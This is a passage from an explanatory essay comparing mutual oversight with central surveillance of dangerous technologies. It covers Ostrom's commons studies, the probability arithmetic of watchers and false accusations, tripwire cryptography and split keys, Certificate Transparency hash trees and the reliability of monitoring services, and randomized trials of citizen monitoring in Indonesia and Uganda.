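Monitors helped, and they helped most where they answered to the people they watched. In one forest in Nepal, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say, and people were beginning to take too much wood. This supports mutual oversight on its main difference from a central regime, which is who oversees the monitors.

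The numbers are not proof that monitoring caused the success, since a community that gets on well may find it easier both to organise guards and to look after its forest. Damage to a forest can also lead a community to start monitoring it. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which villages with guards had worse forests, apparently because villagers hired guards after the forests had deteriorated.

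Experiments avoid some of these problems. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) challenged the assumption that people need an outside enforcer to keep their promises. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, describes the results. A group did best by putting 36 tokens into a shared resource. Self-interested players would be expected to put in 64, and the real players put in even more. When players could pay a fee to fine each other, they used the resource better but spent so much on fees and fines that they ended up worse off. Some of the fines looked like revenge. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own penalties earned 90% of the maximum, though these groups may have been more cooperative to begin with.

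Talking may have mattered more than the fines. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that informal agreements increased cooperation but peer punishment did not, with or without those agreements.

Weak outside enforcement can work less well than letting people talk to one another. Ostrom reports a field experiment in Colombia in which people from five villages could discuss how much to take from a forest, while people from five other villages faced an imposed limit, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection in each round. The villagers under the imposed limit took more. This counts against a distant authority that seldom inspects, which is the kind most poor rural areas can expect. It is weak evidence about Bostrom's Panopticon, which would inspect all the time.

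Farmers who share a canal live side by side for generations, can see one another's fields, and usually commit only small offences. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka knew that almost everyone else was cutting wood illegally. The inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, and the commons survived because people took only what they desperately needed. Inspectors could not safely show the same tolerance to a laboratory printing a virus. Ostrom notes that in some settings a single offence can do substantial harm.

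### How many watchers does it take?

A crowd of poor watchers can be surprisingly good at noticing things. Suppose each watcher has a chance *q* of noticing a particular misuse, and there are *n* watchers whose chances are independent. The chance that one watcher misses it is 1 − *q*, and the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

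With illustrative figures of *q* = 2% and *n* = 100, the result is about 87%. With 200 watchers it would be 98%.

But some acts are invisible to everyone. If 30% of misuse happens where no watcher can see it, the hundred watchers notice only 70% of 87%, or about 61%, and adding more could never raise that above 70%. Bostrom's worst cases call for stopping more than 99.9% of attackers. If every act were visible, 342 of these watchers would be enough to notice 99.9% of them, but if one act in a hundred were hidden, no number of watchers could notice more than 99%. A way to reveal hidden acts, such as the freedom tag, is therefore more useful than extra watchers, whatever the tag's flaws.

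The watchers must also be independent. If a hundred people each see only what one of ten newspapers prints, they are no better than ten watchers, and their chance of noticing drops to 18%.

Adding watchers can also add false accusations. Suppose a million people use a technology, ten of them misuse it, and each user has a hundred watchers. Each watcher has a one-in-100,000 chance of wrongly accusing an innocent user, which is lower than most people could manage. The watchers would accuse about 1,000 innocent people and notice about nine of the ten misusers, so fewer than one accusation in a hundred would be true. One investigator, spending a working day on each case, would need more than four years to check them all.

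The table compares this with other arrangements, keeping the same made-up error rates.

| Arrangement | Misusers noticed, out of 10 | Innocent people accused, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent watchers, any one of whom can accuse | 8.7 | 1,000 |
| 100 independent watchers, with 30% of misuse hidden | 6.1 | 1,000 |
| 100 independent watchers, two of whom must agree | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 100 watchers in ten groups that see the same things | 1.8 | 100 |
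| 100 independent watchers, ten of them bribed to keep quiet | 8.4 | 900 |
| One agency with an 87% chance of noticing | 8.7 | 10 |

An agency that detects misuse as well as the whole crowd does makes far fewer false accusations, because it has only one chance to be wrong about each person. But anyone who captures the agency can cut its figure from 8.7 to zero, while bribing a tenth of the crowd barely changes the crowd's result.

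Requiring two watchers to agree nearly eliminates the false alarms, but it also misses about a third of the misusers the crowd would otherwise have noticed. This works only if the watchers make their mistakes independently. Suppose one innocent user in 10,000 does something that looks sinister to everybody, as a vaccine laboratory might by printing fragments of a virus. Then a hundred innocent people stay under suspicion however many watchers have to agree, and clearing them requires a judge who understands the work.

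### The conditions for success

Mutual watching prevents most misuse through deterrence, so it depends on people being deterred by the threat of punishment. Someone who considers only gain and loss will hold back if the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment is greater than the gain. With a 61% chance of punishment, the penalty has to be more than about 1.6 times the gain. With a one-in-16 chance, it has to be more than 16 times the gain. Threats don't deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, so watchers can stop these people only by noticing their preparations and getting someone to intervene.

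The preparations therefore have to be observable. Peterson, writing in Reason, observes that aircraft could once find an enemy's weapons factories, whereas chemical and biological weapons are smaller, cheaper and easier to hide. A start-up in a neighbour's garage might be making weapons instead. A central regime has this problem too, but it can order an inspection of the garage.

The harm also has to come slowly enough for people to respond. If a supplier takes a week to notice a strange order, a committee takes a month to meet and the police take another week, the whole response takes about six weeks. That is fast enough to stop a laboratory that needs a year to make its virus, but not one that needs two weeks. An agency able to lock the laboratory's equipment remotely might need only seconds. Farmers who share a canal can respond slowly because a night's stolen water can be made up the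 following week.

Independent watchers need separate sources of information and different reasons for looking, so Practical Ethics recommends spreading the means of surveillance among organisations with different goals. A central regime can do without this variety as long as its one agency is honest and competent.

Finally, mutual oversight needs a sanction that works even on offenders who do not care what others think of them, and that is applied evenly. Brin expects that with enough openness everyone will turn out to have broken some law, which will protect people from prosecution and in time force the laws to be reformed. Peterson doubts that this will help anyone in the meantime, because the authorities enforce laws unevenly. Peterson once had to tell a friend, a kind and law-abiding family man, that owning a decorated walking stick with a small sword inside made him a felon under California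 law. If everyone is guilty of something and everyone can see it, whoever chooses which cases to prosecute has a great deal of power. Practical Ethics recommends that a society either enforce a law consistently or repeal it, which is good advice but hard to follow.

### Does the state do the real work?

Brin's arenas all seem to depend on a state. A court's verdict matters because officials will carry it out, traders rely on contracts that a court will enforce, and a defeated president who refused to leave office would eventually face the police. If so, mutual oversight might be little more than central control that the public can watch.

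Brin's favourite counterexample is a crossroads with four stop signs, where drivers take turns by nods and glances without a police officer. But a public authority put up the signs and licensed the drivers, and they can go to court if they crash. The example shows that people can do the everyday work of watching and giving way themselves when the state provides this support. Brin expected credibility to be the main means of enforcement in his online debates, as honour once was for duellists. That can work on a politician or a company, but not on someone who hides and doesn't care what others think.

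The commons are better evidence because their users did punish each other without outside help. But Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, finds that the state played a background role in Ostrom's own cases. The state can threaten to impose a solution if users fail to agree, supply impartial information, provide a place to negotiate, and help with monitoring and punishment. The Philippine irrigators formed a legal corporation in 1978 because a new water code gave water rights only to individuals and legal persons. Irrigators in New Mexico still share water under agreements reached in territorial courts more than a century ago.

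A state can also weaken such arrangements by ignoring them. In Ingram and Hong's volume, Ostrom explains that communities without official recognition have had to rely almost entirely on unanimous consent to change their rules, because any member who lost a vote could call in the authorities.

The objection is therefore right that mutual oversight usually needs a state behind it, especially when the sanction is force. But this does not make it central control, as long as others can check the state. George Holliday, a citizen, supplied the video evidence against police officers, and a court judged them. The state had the power of arrest, but its own officers were also being watched.

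Countries have no higher state to back up their agreements. Mansbridge concludes that problems such as global warming require new international bodies to do the state's four jobs without losing the local knowledge and commitment that make cooperation work. Where no such body exists, a government that breaks an agreement faces only the consequences that other governments and its own citizens are willing to impose.

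## Can many parties watch without seeing everything?

Watchers cannot notice an act that leaves no visible trace, however many of them there are. Sensors in every laboratory and home would reveal far more, but they would also expose everyone's private life to whoever could read the data. Bostrom's critics at the Foresight Institute accept that such sensors may be necessary. They propose a "multipolar active shield", built so that nobody, including its operators, can read the data unless it contains signs of an attack.

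Nobody has built a full system that lets many parties monitor powerful technologies without seeing everything, but engineers have built or tested some of its parts. All the major web browsers already support Certificate Transparency, a system in which many parties check one another's records.

### The multipolar active shield

The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler uses "active shield" to mean a network of machines that detects attacks and responds to them automatically. In the Foresight version, sensors would record how people use dangerous technologies and encrypt the recordings. Software would search the encrypted data for signs of an attack, and robots would stop the attacker. The shield would be "multipolar", meaning that different parties would control different parts of it and could combine against any part that went rogue.

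The Foresight critics compare biology with nuclear weapons to explain why so much monitoring would be needed. Hardly anyone has a private reason to trade in uranium, so inspectors can look for it without learning much about people's lives. Dangerous biology happens at the scale of molecules, in small rooms, on machines also used to make medicines. Monitoring would have to be very close to tell the two uses apart, and the critics concede that private homes may not remain off limits.

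Brin would let everyone see everything. The Foresight critics agree that this would expose abuses, but they object that it would destroy privacy without making people equal, because a state with thousands of analysts would learn far more from the same recordings than a citizen could. They prefer tripwire monitoring, which would keep ordinary recordings hidden from both the state and citizens.

Somebody has to choose what sets off a tripwire, and it catches only the dangers its designers thought of. The Foresight critics hope that engineers will be able to simulate nanotechnology well before they can build it, which would leave time to identify dangerous designs. Biology may give less warning, because people can already build new pathogens.

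The software that controls the robots would be open for anyone to inspect, and every machine able to kill would carry a recorder, with the footage made public after a delay. The critics would accept an initial delay of twenty years because they think governments might shorten it once they had agreed to the principle of public release. But a delay that long would do little to deter a commander who expected to retire before the footage came out.

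| Part of the shield | What it would do | Closest thing that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted sensors | Record activity without letting anyone read the recordings | Face-recognition systems that look for a suspect in encrypted images |
| Tripwire | Reveal data only when it meets an agreed condition | ThinThread, a cancelled US prototype |
| Shared rules | Stop any one party from changing how the shield works | Blockchains such as Ethereum, whose participants check one another's copies of a record |
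| Enforcement machines | Stop attackers, including parts of the shield that go rogue | Armed drones, each under the control of one military |

The shield also depends on how the parties divide their power. If five parties had equal force, three could stop two, but nobody could stop three that conspired. Real military power is much less evenly divided, and the Foresight critics admit that the United States and China would have to give up a good deal of theirs. If one country owned most of the robots, the shield would in practice be a central regime, regardless of its rules.

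### Searching without reading

The researcher Ben Garfinkel offered a simple model of tripwire monitoring in a 2018 talk. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it closed and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer can leave the bag closed unless the dog barks. The owner can see that a dog did the search and hear whether it barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about the result.

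The dog in Garfinkel's example never makes a mistake. A dog that wrongly barked at one harmless bag in a hundred would still spare the other 99 owners a search, but the more false alarms a tripwire raises, the less privacy it protects. Garfinkel points out that software's error rate is at least easy to measure, whereas few people know how often an officer's hunches are right.

Software can also search data it cannot read. If someone robs three banks, the police may want to know whose phone was near all of them. Traditionally they would collect the records of every phone near each bank, which might cover tens of thousands of people. Garfinkel cites a 2014 paper that shows how to find the phone numbers common to all three sets without revealing the others.

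One way to do this uses encryption in which the order of the keys does not matter. Three organisations each hold a secret key. Three lists of phone numbers each pass through all three organisations, and each organisation shuffles the list and adds its own layer of encryption. A number on all three lists becomes the same unreadable string in each, so anyone can spot the match without learning the number. The organisations then remove their layers from the matching strings only, and if one of them refuses, nobody can read anything.

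Garfinkel's other example is tax fraud. When one company claims tax back on a purchase, another company should have reported the sale. A 2015 protocol finds mismatches without showing the companies' accounts to the tax office. Garfinkel believed the Estonian government had used it, but that is weak evidence that it works on a large scale.

An agency can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel describes Joshua Kroll's work on using such proofs to show that an authority is following an approved procedure without disclosing the procedure. For example, an agency that screens DNA orders could prove that it checked every customer against the same list without publishing the list for wrongdoers to study. Garfinkel suggests that similar methods could help countries verify arms agreements without exposing weapons designs. Others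 have since proposed confidential checks on the computers used for AI.

In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, extended this kind of checking to street surveillance, proposing on his own website public cameras whose workings anyone can verify. A published design would not be enough, because the installed cameras might not match it, so somebody would have to open some of them and look. If officials had tampered with 5% of the cameras, inspectors who opened 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those. If officials had tampered with only one camera in a thousand, inspectors would need to open about 3,000 for the same chance. Random inspection would therefore catch widespread spying much more easily than a few cameras aimed at particular people.

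### ThinThread and the holders of the key

The US National Security Agency (NSA) once came close to using a tripwire. According to the Foresight Institute, the agency stored the data it collected without encryption and relied on rules about what its analysts could search for. William Binney, then a senior NSA official, tried to build the limits into the system itself. His prototype, ThinThread, kept each person's data encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect that person with a serious crime. The NSA cancelled ThinThread and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

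ThinThread would have depended on judges willing to refuse requests. The Foresight critics say the court that handled such requests approved almost all of them and had become a rubber stamp. A high approval rate could also mean that officials brought only strong cases, but outsiders could not tell because the court worked in secret. The more basic weakness was that one agency owned both the data and the safeguard, so it could remove the safeguard without asking anyone.

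Cryptographers can avoid this by splitting a key among, for example, five holders, so that any three can unlock the data together but any two learn nothing. The holders might be a court, a police force, a civil liberties group, a university and a foreign government. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being corrupt enough to help with an illegal search, and a separate 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate one.

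| Who can unlock the data | Chance that an illegal search succeeds | Chance that a legitimate search fails |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five holders | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 41% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why the number of holders matters less than how many must agree. Requiring three of five to agree is safer in both respects than trusting one agency. Like a crowd of watchers, the holders must be independent, which they would not be if the same government appointed all five.

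### A working system: Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency protects people from impostors on the web. When someone visits their bank's website, the site presents a certificate, which ties its name to a cryptographic key and is signed by a company or public body called a certificate authority. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless or compromised authority can endanger everybody. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes that attack as the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency.

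Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original rules. The system does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. It makes sure that the authority cannot do so in secret. The Certificate Transparency project's own guide describes how a certificate passes through it:

1. The owner of a website asks an authority for a certificate and proves that they control the site.
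2. The authority writes a draft certificate, which browsers will not accept, and sends it to public logs. These are records to which anyone can add but from which nobody is supposed to delete.
3. Each log returns a signed promise to add the draft, usually within 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the promises into the finished certificate and sends it to the owner.
5. When someone visits the site, their browser checks for these promises. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
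6. Services called monitors copy new entries from the logs and alert the owner when a certificate names their site.

An owner who is alerted to a certificate they never requested can complain to the authority, which can cancel it. Browser makers can also stop trusting the authority. The logs have helped expose rogue certificates issued by large companies, including Symantec.

If one world agency issued every certificate, there would be only one organisation to guard, but if an insider forged a certificate, the agency would hold the only full record of what it had issued. Under Certificate Transparency, a forger needs help from a certificate authority and also has to publish the evidence or corrupt at least two logs. The system also lets website owners check for forgeries, which suits them because they know which certificates for their sites are genuine and have a strong interest in catching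 the fakes.

### How a log proves what it contains

A log's operator might take a bribe to omit an entry or delete it later, so outsiders need a way to check. Copying the whole log to check one entry would be impractical. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) found in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that entries average about 6 kilobytes, so a billion entries would take up about 6 terabytes. With a hash tree, a proof that one of those entries is in the log takes less than one kilobyte.

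A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, here 32 bytes long. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

Suppose a log has seven entries. The operator hashes each entry to get A to G, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that A and B give AB, C and D give CD, and E and F give EF. G has no partner and moves up unchanged. The same step turns AB and CD into ABCD, and EF and G into EFG. Finally, the operator hashes those two together to get a single hash called the root, then signs and publishes it.

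To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: C, AB and EFG. The person checking already has the entry and computes the remaining hashes.

| The checker hashes | And gets |
|---|---|
| The fourth entry | D |
| C with D | CD |
| AB with CD | ABCD |
| ABCD with EFG | The root |

If the result matches the signed root, the entry must be in the log, because nobody could have found substitute hashes that lead to the same root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. Starting from one entry, thirty doublings give about 1.07 billion entries, so 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, are enough for a log with a billion entries.

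The tree also lets a checker detect changes to earlier entries. A checker who saved the root when the log had four entries already has ABCD. When the log reaches seven entries, the operator sends EFG, and the checker combines it with ABCD to get the new root. If the operator had altered the second entry, the new root would contain a different ABCD, and the check would fail.

### When different people see different logs

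A dishonest operator can get around these checks by keeping two trees. The operator shows the victim a tree with a forged certificate for a bank, and shows the bank and the monitors a tree without it. Each tree grows correctly, so everyone's checks succeed. The two groups can detect the trick only by comparing roots, which researchers call gossiping.

A log operator could also promise to add a forged certificate to the log and never do it. The victim's browser could catch this by asking for proof that the certificate was added, but the request would tell the operator which website the person was visiting. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no major browser known to make this check itself, and gives privacy and efficiency as the reasons. So checking even a public record can reveal private information about the person checking.

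Google's solution is for Chrome to send the logs' promises to a Google service, which checks whether the logs kept them. Chrome does this only for users who opt in, and only for a random selection of certificates. Treitz used software that analyses security protocols to find out when the system can identify everyone responsible for a false certificate without blaming anyone innocent. Ordinary Certificate Transparency could do this only if the log was honest. Google's check removed that requirement, but gossiping did not. However, Google's check makes the system somewhat more centralised, because one company does the checking for everybody who uses it.

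Systems of this kind still need either a bulletin board that everyone trusts or some outside way to gossip. *Fortress* (2026) proposes relying on users' social connections instead. Messaging apps could use people's existing contact lists to compare what the service has shown each of them. An operator who wanted to deceive one person would then have to deceive that person's contacts as well. The proposed design suits services whose users are connected to one another better than it suits websites visited by strangers.

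### Do the monitors find everything?

Few owners could watch the logs themselves. Li and colleagues calculated that in 2018 the smallest adequate set of logs was growing by about 28 gigabytes a day. Most owners rely on a monitoring service instead, so a logged certificate can go unnoticed if the service misses it.

Li and colleagues searched five services for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites and pooled the results. Each service missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the pooled certificates. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked an industry mailing list about a later version of this study, Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, one of the five services, disputed it. He wrote that the researchers had read only the first page when his service returned several pages of results, and that they could not name one valid certificate it had missed.

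Ayer has a commercial interest, but his complaints are specific, and another experiment in the same study fits them. The researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own websites, so they knew what each service should find. SSLMate and three other services returned all of them within eight hours. Facebook's service was still missing 21 about four weeks later. The study's 47.1% figure for SSLMate is therefore doubtful, but at least one large service did have a serious problem.

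In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues give a clearer picture because they separated late results from lost ones. They searched six services for the certificates of nearly 4,000 websites over 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 different certificates.

| Service | Missed at some point | Missed every time |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
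| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

Many of the certificates that the better services missed were only delayed, and crt.sh eventually returned everything. Most of the certificates Entrust missed were left out because it limited each search to 5,000 results. These figures describe the services in 2020. Sun and colleagues compared each service with the pooled results of all six, so they could not have detected a certificate that every service missed.

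Some of the faults would have helped an attacker. Entrust's search treated capital and small letters as different, so a forger could have hidden a certificate by mixing them in the website's name. Sun and colleagues propose "watchers" that send the same search to several monitors and compare the answers. Their prototype found 14 possible faults in the six services. A website owner can get some of the same protection by using two services.

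Checking logs is dull work that rarely turns anything up, and even a good monitor doesn't help an owner who ignores it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without authorisation from Cloudflare, which uses that address for a service that helps devices find websites. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out. Cloudflare operates logs, sells security services and runs a monitor that alerts customers to this kind of mistake, yet it admitted that it had "failed three times". Its monitor missed certificates for numerical addresses, its staff received too many alerts to review, and because of that volume they had not switched on alerts for all the company's names.

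Once Cloudflare's team picked up the warning, Microsoft blocked the certificates the same day, and Fina cancelled the last of them within 20 hours. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them, and Fina said it had issued them for internal tests. Outsiders could catch the mistake only because the records were public. They were also lucky, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1, unlike browsers, does not require certificates to be logged, so an authority with bad intentions could have left them out of the logs.

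### Secret leaks and false readings

Certificate Transparency can publish everything because certificates are not secret. An active shield would hold recordings of people's lives, so it could not publish all its records. The Foresight Institute critics admit that this secrecy makes leaks very hard to detect. The other parties would notice if one party's robot attacked somebody, but not if its technician quietly copied a recording. The shield's operators would have to prove that it was not leaking information while keeping that information hidden, a difficulty the critics call "double non-transparency".

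The holders of a split key could refuse to unlock anyone's data until the request appeared in a public log, stored as a hash tree. The public could then count the searches, and a court could examine each one afterwards. If the holders kept to this rule, the log would expose secret searches made through the proper channel, but not three corrupt holders who bypassed the log, a sensor that sent out a second copy before encrypting the first, or an officer who photographed the screen after a genuine alert.

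A central agency has the same trouble with its own staff, and fewer outsiders to notice it. Garfinkel mentions that people inside the NSA used the word LoveInt for looking up the records of partners and former partners. Software does not do this on its own initiative, which is one reason to automate searches, but the people who control the software still might.

The readings may also be false. Blockchain engineers call this the oracle problem. A program that acts on reports about the physical world cannot check whether they are true. A hash tree can prove that a laboratory's DNA synthesiser reported a harmless sequence, but not that the machine printed that sequence. Certificate Transparency works despite this problem because each website's owner knows which certificates for the site are genuine, whereas nobody outside the laboratory knows what the synthesiser printed.

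Comparing independent records, as the Estonian protocol does with purchases and sales, would make lying harder. A laboratory that reported printing 1,000 short sequences but bought enough chemicals for 10,000 would have to explain the difference. The method fails if the laboratory and its supplier lie together, or if the dangerous sequence uses no more material than the harmless one it replaced. False readings seem to be an urgent problem from the start, since an attacker could tamper with a sensor on the day it was installed. The Foresight critics treat them as urgent only after engineers have solved the other problems.

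### Who deploys first?

The transition to a shield might be more dangerous than the finished system. If one country switched on its part before its rivals were ready, it might be able to disable their weapons while keeping its own. That could provoke the same pre-emptive attack that the Foresight critics fear from an attempt at world government. The critics acknowledge that this objection applies to their own proposal and say they have "no simple answer".

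They suggest that countries share the designs, test the rules together and deploy at the same moment. As a precedent, they cite the United States' offer to share its technology for preventing unauthorised launches with other nuclear powers. That technology was easy to share because it made each country's own weapons safer without threatening anyone else's. Deploying a shield simultaneously is harder, because each country would need to know that the others were not starting early, and the monitoring system meant to detect this would not yet be running.

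A country that can build a shield that protects privacy could also build one that does not, and the NSA's choice after ThinThread is a discouraging precedent. The Foresight critics fear that a shield could become a permanent military takeover, but they argue that governments will automate surveillance and force anyway, with fewer safeguards if nobody attempts something better. Certificate Transparency was able to spread one browser at a time because it only logs certificates publicly and cannot disable anyone's weapons. Tripwires without robots might also spread gradually, and they would leave the use of force to police and courts that citizens can already watch.

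## Does monitoring by citizens work when it is tried?

Citizens can already watch the police, and in many places they can also watch publicly paid builders, nurses and officials. Over the past two decades, researchers have tested what happens when citizens are encouraged to do so. They encourage randomly chosen communities and compare them with the rest, so any difference is unlikely to arise because some communities were already better run. Encouragement alone usually achieved little, but it sharply reduced a few kinds of misconduct.

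### Auditors and villagers on Java's roads

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared central audits with monitoring by villagers in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel so that people could use it in the rainy season. The government gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived, or by persuading neighbours to work unpaid and then claiming wages for them.

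The programme already included some participatory monitoring. The money came in three instalments, and the team had to explain its spending at an open village meeting before receiving the second and third. But out of about 2,500 adults, only 30 to 50 usually came, and most of them belonged to the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head sent the invitations, so the head could decide who watched.

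Olken tested government audits and citizen participation, assigning each independently at random, so some villages got both and some got neither. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. In 283 villages, Olken's staff announced before building started that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In 401 villages, the staff had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each accountability meeting. In about half of those 401 villages, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers could put the form in a sealed box, and a staff member read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

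To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. Some material always gets lost in building, so Olken had four short test roads built without theft to measure the normal loss. Any spending a village claimed beyond the engineers' estimate counted as missing. On average, about 24% of the money was missing.

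| Remedy | Missing without it | Missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, nearly a third. Olken's estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 points depending on the method, and the lowest could be due to chance. On average, the invitations and comment forms had a small effect that could easily be due to chance. An audit cost the government $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

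Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit. The expectation of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than the visit itself, as we would expect if the audits worked by deterrence.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and could not prove a crime. Some officials may also have turned to favouritism that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with a base of about 30% of all households that had such work. Olken suspects that these jobs replaced some of the stolen money, but concedes that relatives might have been more reliable workers.

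The government's audits also relied on villagers for much of the punishment. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they worried mainly about public embarrassment and the next election. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years.

### Why villagers guarded wages but not rocks

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people a meeting, and the number of ordinary villagers went from 16 to 29. Where villagers had comment forms, they returned about 140 before each meeting. But meetings took serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, only about 3% of the time. The comment forms raised that figure by 1.5 percentage points. Olken calculates that even if each extra action had ended all theft in its village, the average loss would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

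Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost of a road. Olken doubts that this was because villagers could see wages more easily than they could measure gravel, since their suspicions of corruption matched inflated prices for materials better than they matched missing wages.

The better explanation is that villagers had more to gain from protecting wages than materials. If the team had claimed a labourer's wages, the labourer could go to the meeting and ask for them. Missing gravel cost each villager little. A quarter of $8,800 shared among 2,500 adults is less than a dollar each, and anyone who complained at the meeting would have had to face the village head afterwards. Consistent with this explanation, invitations did less to protect wages where more of the workers came from other villages and so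 could not attend. Olken calls that result speculative because the study did not randomize where workers came from. It does fit the canals Ostrom studied, where farmers watch the gate while waiting for their own water.

The effect of the comment forms also depended on who distributed them. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, about as much as with an audit, when schoolchildren took the forms home, but it did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The forms the heads distributed came back with more favourable comments, even though more money was missing in those villages, and Olken infers that the heads had given them to supporters of the project.

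Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, offer another reason for the disappointing average. Building on Olken's experiment, they find that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. People may see less point in watching if they know that auditors are coming. Researchers who divide up an old experiment can find patterns that arose by chance, but the audits were randomly assigned, so the comparison is fair. If the finding holds, citizen monitors may add little to a working central regime and be most useful where that regime is absent or has failed.

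### Clinics in Uganda

Government clinics in Uganda are supposed to treat people for free. In one survey, researchers making unannounced visits found only 29% of staff present, and 88% of households said that health workers selling clinic drugs privately was an important reason for poor service. Both problems hurt patients directly, so patients should have a strong motive to monitor the clinics.

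Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, tested citizen monitoring of rural clinics in Uganda. Local organisations held two rounds of village meetings, in which they encouraged residents to take an interest in their clinic and helped them hold its staff to account. A year later, residents were monitoring the staff more, infants weighed more, and fewer children died before the age of five. These results helped to make community monitoring popular among aid agencies. The research network J-PAL reports, in *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, that the whole research programme covered 75 rural dispensaries.

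Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, set out to repeat the intervention as closely as possible on a larger scale. They compared 187 health centres in 16 districts and followed 7,288 households. The treatment had three parts:

1. Residents and staff received a report card on their health centre, which set its results beside the district average.
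2. Residents and staff met separately to draw up plans. About 100 residents came to a typical meeting.
3. About 50 residents then met four members of staff, and together they wrote a contract about what each side would do. Organisers came back every six months to check on it.

Twenty months later, the researchers found no increase in monitoring by citizens, and they could rule out even a small one. Clinic use had not increased, and child deaths had not fallen. Care improved slightly, with patients a little more likely to have privacy and to hear a clear explanation of their illness, and clinics 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Since residents were not putting more pressure on staff, Raffler and colleagues conclude that the meetings and report cards had influenced the staff directly.

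Raffler and colleagues think the main problem with the meetings was the residents' lack of power. A patient cannot dismiss a nurse or stop their pay. Patients also cannot easily tell whether the shelves are empty because a nurse stole the drugs or because the government never sent them, and the nurse will naturally blame the government. The meetings may also have reached too few people, since fewer than one household in five had heard of them, but Raffler and colleagues think this mattered less because a hundred committed residents should be enough to put pressure on a handful of nurses.

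Local health officials, unlike patients, can discipline staff. They chose whether to attend the meetings, and care improved nearly twice as much where they did. Clinics that interested their officials may have been different to begin with, so this only suggests that their attendance helped. The result agrees with what happened on Java, where the threat of a visit by officials worked better than a bigger meeting.

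The difference in results between the first and second Ugandan experiments still needs explaining. Raffler and colleagues compare six trials of similar programmes and find that the programmes generally worked better where health was worse at the start.

| Place and starting year | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Did citizens press staff harder? | Did more people use the clinics? |
|---|---|---|---|
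| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No |
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No |

Only Björkman and Svensson found that citizens pressed staff harder. In Sierra Leone fewer children died even though citizens did not press staff harder, apparently because more families took their children to a clinic. Six trials in five countries are too few to separate the effect of poor health from everything else that differed. Meetings about a clinic can save lives by reminding people that it exists, and an experimenter who measured only deaths would wrongly attribute the lives saved to monitoring.

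### Forests, wells and police stations

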